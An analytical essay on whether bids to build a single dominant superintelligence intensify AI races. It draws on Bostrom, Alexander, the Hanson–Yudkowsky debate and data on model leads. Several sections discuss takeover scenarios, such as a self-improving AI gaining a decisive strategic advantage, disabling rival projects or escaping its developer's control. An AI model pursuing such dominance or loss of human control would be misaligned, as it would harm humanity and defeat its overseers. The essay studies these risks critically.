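# Racing to build the first singleton: does seeking one dominant superintelligence worsen the competition it is meant to end?

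## What is a singleton, and how could racing to build one defeat its purpose?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hope that a singleton, most likely one run by or through an extremely capable AI system, could end forms of competition that companies and states seem unable to end themselves, especially arms races. One objection is that trying to build such a system could make the competition fiercer. If several parties believe that whoever builds it first will dominate the rest, each has a reason to hurry, to spend less on safety and to work against the others.

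In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the recommendation as a sign that a narrative of a race already under way has taken hold in the United States. They see three dangers in such a race: a rival may win, the race may set off a war, and people may lose control of the AI systems. They judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks.

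### What counts as a singleton

Under Bostrom's definition, the top agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. These powers have to extend to everything within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies could challenge it. Two singletons could both exist if they were too far apart for any causal contact.

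The definition does not specify the kind of agency. A democratic world republic would be a singleton, and so would a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. Some of Bostrom's cases have no ruler. If every advanced culture came to hold the same basic values, those cultures together would count as an agency in his broad sense. A self-enforcing moral code could also qualify. Suppose the code requires its followers to treat each other better than outsiders. Once enough people have adopted it and can check on one another, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it is detailed enough to coordinate action across the whole world, the result is a singleton.

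A singleton could also contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might do only a few background tasks, such as guaranteeing security, so that people hardly noticed it. All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, in which each party follows its own interest and all of them end up worse off than they could have been.

### The case for having one

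A race to the bottom is a competition in which each party gives up something all of them value to avoid falling behind. For example, suppose two neighbouring towns are funded by taxes on local firms. One lowers its tax to attract firms from the other, and the other matches the cut to win them back. The firms end up where they started, and both towns have less money for schools. Neither town can fix this alone, because it would lose firms if it raised its tax again.

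Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, collected fourteen traps of this general kind in his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). The title refers to the god to whom worshippers sacrificed their children in return for victory. In the harshest traps, competitors can sacrifice one good thing to gain an advantage in competing for another. Those who do so prosper, and those who refuse drop out. In the end, everyone has lost what was sacrificed, and their relative positions are about the same as before.

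Inside a country, a government can break this pattern with laws and the force to back them. Citizens do not build private armies against each other because the state would stop them, but states have no such authority above them. Alexander thinks that even a well-run society could not wall itself off, because foreign armies, firms and ideas would go on competing with it. He concludes that the remedy has to cover everybody, so he hopes for what he calls a Gardener, a superintelligence that shares human values and gets so far ahead of the rest of civilisation that it can permanently suppress all competition. He expects disaster if several competing systems reach that level together.

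Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blogger's reply, says this is too pessimistic. Alexander seems to assume that people are 100 per cent selfish, and the reply argues that niceness can triumph once that figure falls to 95. This argument has some force for the two towns, whose councils could meet and agree on a tax, but less for a contest in which one defector could do irreparable harm. People who believe in a race for world dominance picture that kind of contest.

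Alexander also says that monarchs stand outside every competition. This is harder to accept, since a king has to keep his generals and officials loyal. By Bostrom's standard, a ruler whose court can overthrow him has not yet formed a singleton. A machine that doesn't depend on anyone's loyalty looks like a better candidate, which may be part of why people who hope for a singleton look to AI.

Bostrom makes a more sober case for a singleton. He notes that arms races are costly even without war, and that a singleton could avert other dangers, such as a scramble to colonise space that uses up its resources, or evolutionary pressures with dreadful results. But he says a singleton could be bad. When one state goes wrong, others may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers. Under a bad singleton none of these corrections is available, so the whole civilisation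 goes bad with it.

### How one party might get there

The usual way to form a singleton is to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the definition from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is a lead in technology and other things large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. In the argument they reconstruct, AGI would provide this advantage by automating most or all labour. Large numbers of AGI systems working together would speed up economic and technological progress, and superiority in those fields would lead to military superiority. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems repeatedly help to build better AI systems, would create the lead quickly.

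Such an advantage depends on who the rivals are. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a website of the effective altruism movement, points out that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today. The entry also suggests that domination may be much harder to achieve than the power to destroy, because the dominant party may have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

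Great capability does not guarantee the advantage either. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, describes a world in which all the copies of one AI program together outperform the rest of humanity but don't dominate anyone, because different owners control different copies. She also distinguishes whether a project will gain a decisive advantage from whether it will then use that advantage to form a singleton.

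### Taking the top position and agreeing on it

A *bid for a singleton* is an attempt by one company, state or coalition to reach the top position first, without the others' agreement. An *agreed singleton* is a single top-level authority that the parties set up by consent, for example through a treaty or a joint project. The two routes may produce similar singletons, but they affect everyone else differently before the singleton exists.

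Bostrom makes a similar distinction in different words. He lists, among other dangers, a state or small elite getting superintelligence first and using it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. He says that group might well become a singleton, but that a singleton created in advance could have shared the benefits more fairly. He also warns that creating a singleton by force is risky when opponents still have significant power, though he grants that trying to prevent one can be risky too. He thinks support for creating one by consent might grow out of a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations each grew out of a world war.

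The line between one dominant agent and a cooperating group is not perfectly sharp. The essay *Paths to singleton* sorted possible AI futures into those with one dominant agent and those with several. In a 2016 comment, Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that a world which acts in a unified way because its members cooperate should count as a singleton too. The essay's author conceded that the line was blurry and gave an example in which most of the powerful AI systems accept a power-sharing deal and together design an overseer that can take over any of them at will but does nothing except enforce the deal. A coalition can also be both an agreement among its members and a bid for dominance over outsiders, as when ten states pool their AI programmes by treaty and intend to overtake an eleventh.

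The objection applies to bids because it depends on the fear of losing to somebody else. Parties who trust an agreement to create a singleton do not have that fear, though they have other worries, such as cheating or the new authority turning bad.

### Why anyone would make a bid

Some people want to keep a worse party from winning. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the competing companies OpenAI and Anthropic, both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world would be at stake. A person can hold such a view without wanting to dominate the world, and trying to stay ahead of China becomes a bid for a singleton only when the lead is meant to permanently end China's ability to compete.

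Alexander gives a different reason, which is to end destructive competition for everyone's benefit. Others might want to rule. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this among the catastrophic risks of AGI, describing a group or individual that gains control of it and seeks world domination for malevolent ends.

The objection is most serious for people who want to build a singleton to end competition, because a fiercer race is more of what they are trying to end. Someone who wants to stop a worse rival from winning has to ask whether trying to build one first will make that rival move faster. For someone who wants to rule, a fiercer race is only a drawback and doesn't defeat the purpose.

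A rival, though, may not be able to tell these motives apart. It can see data centres, budgets and secrecy, but it has little means of checking a promise not to abuse the resulting power, so good intentions do little to reassure it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a preventive war to keep an adversary from obtaining AGI is especially plausible when that adversary cannot credibly commit in advance not to use AGI for domination.

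### The objection step by step

Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The first developer of superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Whoever believes this gains from being first and fears being second.
3. Speed costs safety.
4. Rivals notice a bid and respond to it.

So a bid for a singleton intensifies the race that the singleton was supposed to end.

People dispute whether any developer could gain such a lead. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a contribution to Grace's notes, considers it unlikely for a small group, since new technologies usually spread. But much of the argument holds even if he is right, because people need only believe in the lead to fear being second. *Paths to singleton* describes how this belief changes incentives. A party that expects several powers to trade with each other in the future can accept coming second. Once it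 suspects that a rival could take everything, it faces a choice "between winning everything and getting nothing", and it may invest in the race even if it thinks the rival is too optimistic.

Someone who favours a bid cannot easily give up the first premise, because a bid is only worth making if it would bring a decisive advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence seem necessary also make it catastrophically dangerous. If a rival's project will deliver a decisive military advantage, a state has reason to treat it as a threat to its existence and intervene by force. And an AI system would deliver such an advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its developer is most likely to lose control of it. The paper assumes that states are rational and well informed. Real governments may not grasp what a project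 could do until very late, and a bid would then meet less resistance than the paper predicts.

The premise that racing reduces safety bears on how dangerous a faster race would be, since a race can speed up without anyone cutting corners. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a developer who cares most about speed will give up some caution for it. They also report the best counterargument, which is that research on making AI systems act as intended may need more capable systems, both to study and to use as research assistants. In that case, slowing the development of frontier systems would also slow safety work.

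Whether a bid to build a singleton worsens the race depends largely on what rivals do when they notice it. They could accelerate, steal the leader's methods, sabotage its project or attack it. They could also decide that they have no chance and give up, in which case the bid would have shortened the race. The objection holds only if enough rivals contest the bid. *Paths to singleton* also mentions that a failed attempt to suppress a project might cause it to rush ahead and neglect safety.

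A defender who grants every premise can still reply that an intense race that soon ends in a good singleton could be better than a milder race that never ends. The bid raises the chance of war, loss of control or a worse winner, but it may also raise the chance of a lasting and decent peace. To show that the bid defeats its purpose, a critic has to show that the added danger outweighs the better chance of peace, which is much harder than showing that bids make people hurry.

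### Would the race run just as fast without bids?

The main counter-argument is that attempts to build a singleton don't make people hurry any more than they would anyway. Advanced AI earns money and strengthens armed forces long before it could dominate anyone, so companies and states already have reason to hurry. *Paths to singleton* allows for a world in which a singleton is so easy to create that one will probably arise without anyone trying to build it. In that world, a developer who gave up the top position might change who wins but not the pace of development.

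Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a partial answer. They say that a race needs a finishing line, and ordinary economic rivalry has none; countries don't race for gross domestic product. If AI brings wealth without domination, the country that comes second can catch up later, and the losers together can hold their own against the winner. Coming second is much less frightening when no one can win total victory. This gives a reason to expect calmer competition if no one tries to build a singleton, but we would need evidence to know how much calmer.

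The same authors wrote in 2025 that, despite the rhetoric, no race to AGI was yet under way, and Rendall and colleagues' 2026 judgement about China supports this view. If they are right, a bid to build a singleton could still start a race between states that has not properly begun. But both views depend on judging governments' intentions, which outsiders can easily get wrong. Rendall and colleagues also note that forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved much closer in recent years. Rapid progress without an all-out race between the superpowers is some evidence for the counter-claim, since it suggests that other motives are already enough to drive fast development.

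Even if true, the counter-claim would not by itself justify making a bid, because a bid that left the pace of research unchanged could still provoke sabotage or war. It would, however, strengthen the argument for bidding to stop a worse winner, since holding back would gain little if rivals were going to race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. But they find that certainty implausible, and they think one side's actions can influence whether the other races at all.

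The premises and the counter-claim can be true or false independently. For example, fear of a decisive lead might drive the race even if such a lead is impossible, and bids to build a singleton might alarm rival states but hardly affect the pace of commercial work. It therefore makes sense to test each claim separately, starting with the belief that the contest is winner-take-all, because that belief alone could start a race.

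## Can believing in a winner-take-all race create one?

On 29 and 30 November 2008, the bloggers Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether believing in a winner-take-all race can create one. Hanson was an economist, and Yudkowsky wrote about how to build a superintelligence that shares human values. Yudkowsky had imagined a state building the first computer emulations of human researchers one day before anyone else. He thought that if advanced nanotechnology already existed, the emulations might speed themselves up to a million times human pace within two hours. Another participant, Carl Shulman, added that anyone who could keep such emulations obedient could also use them to create a global singleton.

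### How talk could start a war

Hanson (2008), in *Total Tech Wars*, replied that people should be careful about describing technology this way. Every new technology benefits some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a contest, and any contest as a total war. People who see a total war believe that the other side will settle only for total victory, that surrender is unacceptable, and that one side's gain is always the other's loss. They conclude that they must never cooperate with the enemy. If they also see a technology as the crucial battle in that war, they will race to get it first and share none of it.

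Believing in a winner-take-all race can create one. Hanson writes that "a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". Suppose one group becomes convinced it is in such a war and hoards its discoveries to turn them into military power later. A second group that would have preferred to trade now faces an opponent who won't cooperate, and Hanson accepts that it might have to treat the situation as a war too. The war can begin without any shooting, because the best strategy may be to grow quietly and strike at the end.

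Careless talk can therefore do harm even if the speaker has no hostile plans, because listeners may take it as evidence of what the speaker will do. Hanson advised listeners not to treat other people's discussion of total war as strong evidence that they will wage one, and advised speakers to avoid giving others good reason to think they will. He also thought that people are too quick to see technological wars, and that governments have wasted money on many projects because they overestimate the advantage of moving first and the harm of letting someone else dominate a technology.

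Hanson granted that a group that made the last breakthrough in emulation might become enormously rich. But he thought it would try to turn its wealth into military dominance only if it saw itself as at war. In a peaceful economy, local winners rarely hurt others much by spending their gains.

### Yudkowsky's three landscapes

Yudkowsky objected that "total tech war" was more inflammatory than any phrase he had used. He preferred "winner-take-all", which he defined the next day in *Singletons Rule OK*. A technology is winner-take-all if, other things being equal, some local party tends to end up with the *option* of becoming a singleton. This definition describes the technology, and leaves open whether the party will use the option and how it would treat everyone else.

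In his comments on Hanson's post, he distinguished three technological landscapes:

- **Smooth:** Nobody takes everything, even if the participants don't share their technology.
- **Steep:** If the participants don't share, one of them pulls ahead through compound growth and dominates the rest. If they do share, the leader controls only a small fraction of the progress and cannot dominate.
- **With cliffs:** Even if the participants share everything up to a certain moment, whoever makes the next discovery has the option of taking over the world. One participant might also leave the sharing arrangement, keep watching what the others publish and add private discoveries until it can take over.

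Yudkowsky held that self-fulfilling prophecies are possible only in the steep landscape. He thought that nanotechnology probably belongs there, but that AI has cliffs. If so, people's beliefs did not create the winner-take-all situation, so changing those beliefs would not be enough to end it.

Hanson answered that anything can look winner-take-all to people who expect others to treat it that way. Anyone who claims that a technology is more winner-take-all than usual therefore needs an argument that does not rest on those expectations, and the argument must be exceptionally good if they claim that AI is far more so than every earlier technology. Hanson allowed that facts about the landscape might supply such an argument, but he had not yet seen one.

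In a further post on 30 November, he wrote that he found it hardest to believe that one AI system could improve fast enough to take over. The whole process would have to take much less time than one team's usual lead over another, and less time than rivals need to react. He did accept that if AI could improve this fast, and nobody could prevent all the other attempts, the only reasonable strategy would be to try to build a friendly system first. So the two men disagreed mainly about whether AI would improve that fast, and less about what to do if it did.

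### Two firms in each landscape

Two hypothetical AI firms, Alder and Birch, compete in a smooth landscape, where Birch can rebuild anything Alder invents within six months and a six-month lead is too short to dominate anyone. Birch's directors nevertheless come to believe that the first firm to succeed will take everything. They work in secret, spend more and skip some tests, and Alder does the same. Ten years later neither firm dominates, and the two have raced because of a belief about the prize that was false throughout.

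Suppose two equally capable firms, Alder and Birch, are working in a steep landscape. Alone, Alder would double its capability every year and Birch would grow by half, though neither knows in advance which would be faster. If they license all their discoveries to each other, both double every year and stay level. Each is content to do this as long as it expects the other to continue. Then Birch's directors come to believe that one firm will take everything. This is false while both firms are licensing, but the directors stop licensing because they believe it, and Alder stops too. Their belief then comes true, because after ten years of working separately Alder is about eighteen times as capable as Birch and can dictate terms to it.

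In a landscape with cliffs, where capability can jump suddenly, the firms might share everything for nine years and stay equally capable. Then Alder finds a way for its system to redesign itself, and the system becomes a thousand times as capable within a week, before Birch can copy the method. Alder can now dominate, regardless of what either firm believed. But beliefs can still affect what happens before the jump, because firms that expect it might race towards it or make an agreement first. Yudkowsky mentioned binding agreements enforced by continuous monitoring or by examining each other's source code.

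So Yudkowsky was right that belief can create the *prize* only in the steep landscape, but it can create a *race* in all three. A race in the smooth landscape is especially wasteful, because nobody can win what they are racing for. The steep case also depends on what the firms want. If Alder knew it was faster and wanted to dominate, it could stop licensing even if it feared no one, so reassuring both firms would not be enough.

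Near the end of the exchange, Hanson similarly argued that projects announcing a plan to take over could cause serious conflict even in a world where new AI systems cannot easily do so. He said that announcing such a plan to the world sounded to him like a declaration of total war. Yudkowsky replied that he had not attacked anyone and did not see all his dealings with the world as zero-sum. Both could be right, since rivals would see the plan but not the intentions behind it. On this view, a public bid for a singleton provokes rivals much more than loose talk about a race does, because it gives them the evidence that Hanson warned speakers not to give.

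### Does race rhetoric change what people do?

Later writers applied the idea to competition between companies and between the United States and China. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the narrative had some basis in fact, since industry research groups were competing for a small pool of talented people and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the American think tank CNAS, also argued that the story of an AI arms race introduces risks of its own.

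Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), this time addressing a stronger story, in which China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He worries, much as Hanson does, that the story could become true by prompting China, which was not racing, to start.

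One of his co-authors set out much of the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan it released in March 2026 mentions only exploring ways to develop general AI, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power as a state-led AGI project would require. This is decent evidence that China had not begun an all-out race, though public plans would not reveal a secret one. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do say they want to build AGI.

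It is harder to show that rhetoric changes behaviour. The article describes many people using the story to get what they want. In 2024, for example, opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models warned that it would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies in both countries use the idea of an arms race to resist regulation. But people can use an argument without believing it, and when they win, it may be for other reasons.

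Donald Trump's repeal of an earlier executive order on AI shows the difficulty. The order had imposed basic safety reporting requirements on AI companies (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that R1, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed that the repeal was right. But DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked the order, so the model can hardly have been his reason. Sacks used the race to justify a decision Trump had already made.

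A clearer case came in May 2026, when Trump called off the signing of a new order a few hours before the ceremony. According to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026), the order contained a voluntary framework for companies to share new models with the government before releasing them. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump told journalists he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, so he gave the race as his reason for postponing a safety measure. It may not have been the only reason. A second report in Fortune (2026) cites a Politico story that Sacks had warned Trump the voluntary checks could turn into a licensing system. Sacks believes the race may be existential, but he also thinks regulation harms American technology companies, and either belief could have led him to oppose the order.

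Some evidence also suggests that many people who talk about a race don't believe the winner will take everything. Transformer reports that the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because officials feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Under Trump, Sacks described winning as having the world run on American technology, and he preferred that Chinese AI systems run on American chips. Both administrations spoke of a race, but their chip policies conflicted. The United States even let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government that believed it was in Hanson's total war would not do. Rendall and colleagues cite this decision as a sign that the government has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

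Some listeners discount the rhetoric, as Hanson advised. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

For the story to be self-fulfilling between states, it has to change what the *rival* does, and there is very little evidence that it does. The best example comes from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, just after the American government released an AI plan whose first line declared a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark describes the mechanism Hanson had in mind, but it is one person's report, and it concerns a domestic argument about safety rather than a decision to race.

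Companies may offer better evidence than countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage that calls the race between the two countries largely a fiction but says that companies, most of them American, are racing each other to AGI. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* reads the early writings of Dario Amodei and Altman as showing a deep conviction that AI is winner-take-all. If that reading is correct, the people who went on to run two of the leading companies already held the belief, but this doesn't show how much faster they moved because of it.

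### What silence cannot do

Yudkowsky asked Hanson whether some claims about AI were "true but forbidden to speak". Hanson said he did not want to forbid anything. But Yudkowsky's question leads to the main reply to critics of race rhetoric. If the first developer could dominate the rest, rivals may discover this for themselves, and a country that avoids the subject could lose to one that doesn't.

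A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests that the answer depends on how much winning matters. It argues that the wartime race for the atomic bomb mattered because the Second World War would have ended differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. It is less clear that coming second, third or fourth mattered as much during the Cold War. Even when winning matters, fears about a rival can be wrong. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their work less cautious.

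Staying silent is also harmful if AI has cliffs. Governments cannot negotiate inspections to prevent a sudden takeover if their officials are unwilling to say that one is possible. The agreements Yudkowsky had in mind would require rivals to discuss the danger openly and well in advance.

This reply is weaker against Hanson's actual request for care and a good argument about the technology. A government can say that a decisive lead may be possible without saying that China is already seeking one or that America must get there first. In a steep landscape, such care could keep the prize from existing. If there is a cliff, it would at best keep rivals calm enough to negotiate before anyone reaches it.

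## Could the first developer gain a decisive and lasting lead?

Advocates of racing generally assume that whoever develops superintelligence first will be able to dominate everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". For that to happen, the leader's systems would have to become far better than anyone else's, and the leader would have to use them to gain power over its rivals before those rivals caught up.

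Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that such a system might be possible in principle but out of reach for a long time. Even if a country could build one soon, its rivals' responses might make the attempt not worthwhile. He thinks advocates usually argue for racing but assume the earlier steps of the argument.

### Takeoff speed and the usual gap

Bostrom analysed the first of these steps in *Superintelligence*. He calls the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to strong superintelligence, far above the combined intellect of present-day humanity, the *takeoff*. Whether one project gets far ahead of the others depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with that project's head start.

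To estimate typical head starts, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. The slower country trailed by roughly 49 months on the atomic bomb, 36 on the hydrogen bomb, 4 on satellites, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on intercontinental missiles and 60 on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. He concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical.

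If a takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before the next project starts. If it lasts decades, several projects can go through it at the same time, and there may never be one far enough ahead to dominate. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome. Bostrom thought in 2014 that a takeoff, if it came at all, would probably be explosive.

He argues that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the skilled effort spent improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. At first people supply most of the effort. After a point he calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort available for the next one. Progress then accelerates unless the difficulty of further improvement rises as quickly as the effort.

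A modest head start could be decisive even in a takeoff that lasts a year. In Bostrom's example, a project needs nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before its nearest rival. When the leader finishes, the rival is three months short of the crossover. Bostrom thinks the leader could use its advantage to disable competing projects and form a singleton.

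Leads usually stay small because followers can copy the leader's ideas instead of discovering them independently. But Bostrom doubts that copying still works when a follower is too far behind, since it may not understand the leader's methods or may lack the technology they require. An AI system doing its own research would also have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

### What a four-month lead is worth

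If capability doubles every *D* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the follower. A four-month lead therefore makes the leader twice as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

The importance of these factors depends on what doubles. Suppose it is the amount of research a developer's AI systems can do in a month. A follower that does half as much research as the leader can still compete, especially if it picks better problems. A follower that does a sixteenth as much would find it much harder to compete, though sixteen times the research doesn't necessarily produce sixteen times the progress.

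The calculation's most important assumption is that the follower doesn't speed up, but stays exactly four months behind on the same curve. Suppose the leader doubles its capability every month, but the follower learns enough from the leader's products to make four doublings in the time the leader makes three. The follower starts sixteen times behind, is eight times behind after three months, and catches up after a year. That would prevent the leader from dominating if it needed two years to do so, but not if it needed only two months. A plateau would also help the follower, which could keep improving after the leader had stopped.

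A follower can speed up through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a better one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, many observers credit distillation for much of the recent progress of Chinese companies, although several of the companies deny it. American developers have made distillation harder, and Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026. If these defences work, leads could lengthen even without a takeoff.

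### How long leads last now

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 tests into an index of what language models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen other models then led between its displacement and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days. GPT-4's year in first place did not bring OpenAI close to domination, so a long lead is not enough when the systems are weak.

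The leading *company* changes less often than the seven-week figure suggests, because most of the models that overtook OpenAI's were also OpenAI's. By the point estimates in Epoch's table, OpenAI regained first place in August 2025 or earlier, lost it to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for about three weeks late that year, then regained it and still held it in June 2026. But its rivals stayed close. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 about seven weeks after GPT-5.5 Pro, and it scores 161.0 in that table, compared with 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro. ProPakistani, a technology news site, reported scores from another edition of the index that put Claude Fable 5 one point ahead. Both differences are well within the index's margin of error.

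The gaps are wider for developers outside this leading group. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understate this gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for that would put open models nearer to eight months behind.

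How far China trails the United States depends on the measure. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. CAISI, an American government centre that tests AI models, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model OpenAI had released eight months earlier. It also said the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the centre probably has a political agenda and that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap. By late November 2026, Tom's Hardware was reporting that the lag might reach nine months, partly because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries.

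Other reports say that China has almost caught up. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives a difference of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who compared scores on the LiveBench test and put the gap at 3 per cent in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Anthropic's best model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's scored 81.1.

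These percentages are a poor guide to who could dominate whom. Scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test, even if their abilities on harder work still differ widely. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's model lost about 14 per cent more points than Anthropic's, so the gap looks wider when measured by points lost. A lag in months is easier to interpret, and most of these estimates put China six to nine months behind.

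The table shows what such leads would amount to at two illustrative rates of progress.

| Lead | Factor if capability doubles every four months | Factor if capability doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks (median time a model stays in first place) | 1.3 | 3 |
| 4 months (open-weight models in 2026) | 2 | 16 |
| 7 months (Chinese models, average since 2023) | 3.4 | 128 |
| 14 months (Chinese models, largest gap since 2023) | 11 | 16,384 |

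At the slower rate, none of these leads looks decisive. At the faster rate, the usual gap between the United States and China might be decisive, but the gap between the leading American companies would still be small. All the measurements come from models that outsiders could test, so a company that kept its best system for its own research could be further ahead than the measurements indicate.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

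Progress would most likely become that fast if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Epoch's scores allow a rough check on whether anything like this has begun. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, or 0.8 points a month. By April 2026 it had risen another 9 to 11 points, depending on the edition of the index, or 1.1 to 1.3 points a month.

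Progress sped up, but more chips, more money or better training methods could explain that without AI helping to do the research. If a feedback loop inside one company were already strong, its rivals should be finding it harder to keep up. The near-tie between OpenAI and Anthropic in June 2026 gives no sign of this.

Mateusz also cautions that nobody knows what would start repeated self-improvement, where it would stop, or whether it would arrive soon enough to serve a government's plans. This uncertainty counts against a confident bid for dominance, but it doesn't rule out a sudden lead.

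One objection to a decisive lead is that a single project would have to out-invent the whole world. Daniel Kokotajlo discusses this objection in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, which argues that such a lead is possible even when progress is gradual. He accepts that the leading nations of the Industrial Revolution kept each other in check because there were always several of them, but he thinks a project could out-invent everyone else after an intelligence explosion. As Yudkowsky points out, a leader can also keep using what everyone else publishes, so it needs to surpass the others only in what they keep from each other.

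### From a better model to dominance

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the policy institute IAPS, says that the United States would not cross a threshold into supremacy by reaching superintelligence a week before China. Its advantage would depend on the size of the gap, and China would probably keep its position if its systems were always nearly as good. Even a country with a very large lead would have to overcome several obstacles to turn it into power over others before the gap closed.

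Nuclear weapons are the most obvious obstacle to a decisive lead. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that discussions of military AGI generally leave them out. A state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike can deter an enemy whose conventional forces are overwhelmingly superior. To dominate such a state, the first developer would have to disable nearly all of its nuclear forces at once, or defend itself against the ones it missed.

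Superintelligence might give its first developer a decisive and lasting lead. Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) warns that a state with much better AI could threaten the balance between nuclear powers, which depends on each side's weapons surviving an attack. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* lists some imagined "wonder-weapons", including a cyberattack that completely disarms the enemy and a way to locate all its nuclear weapons. It doubts that speed of thought matters so much on a real battlefield. A disarming attack would also have to work the first time, without a rehearsal against the real enemy, and a handful of surviving missiles could destroy several cities. A cautious government might hold back even if its AI system estimated a 95 per cent chance of success.

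Factories and energy are another obstacle. An AI system might design a new missile defence in an afternoon, but building it would still take parts and power, and the country with the better models is not clearly ahead in supplying them. The Next Web reports that American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, but that China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate and leads in energy infrastructure. The United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing power for AI in May 2025, against China's 15 per cent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*. It could therefore reach superintelligence first and still be slower than China to build what its systems had designed.

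Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* treats Washington's belief that it can "lock in" a lead as hubris. A defender of the belief could answer that superintelligent systems would soon design better robots and better ways to make them, but that would take time too. If the leader is seven months ahead and needs two years to build a dominant army, its rival can have similar systems working on countermeasures for the last seventeen months of that period, unless the gap in capability has kept growing.

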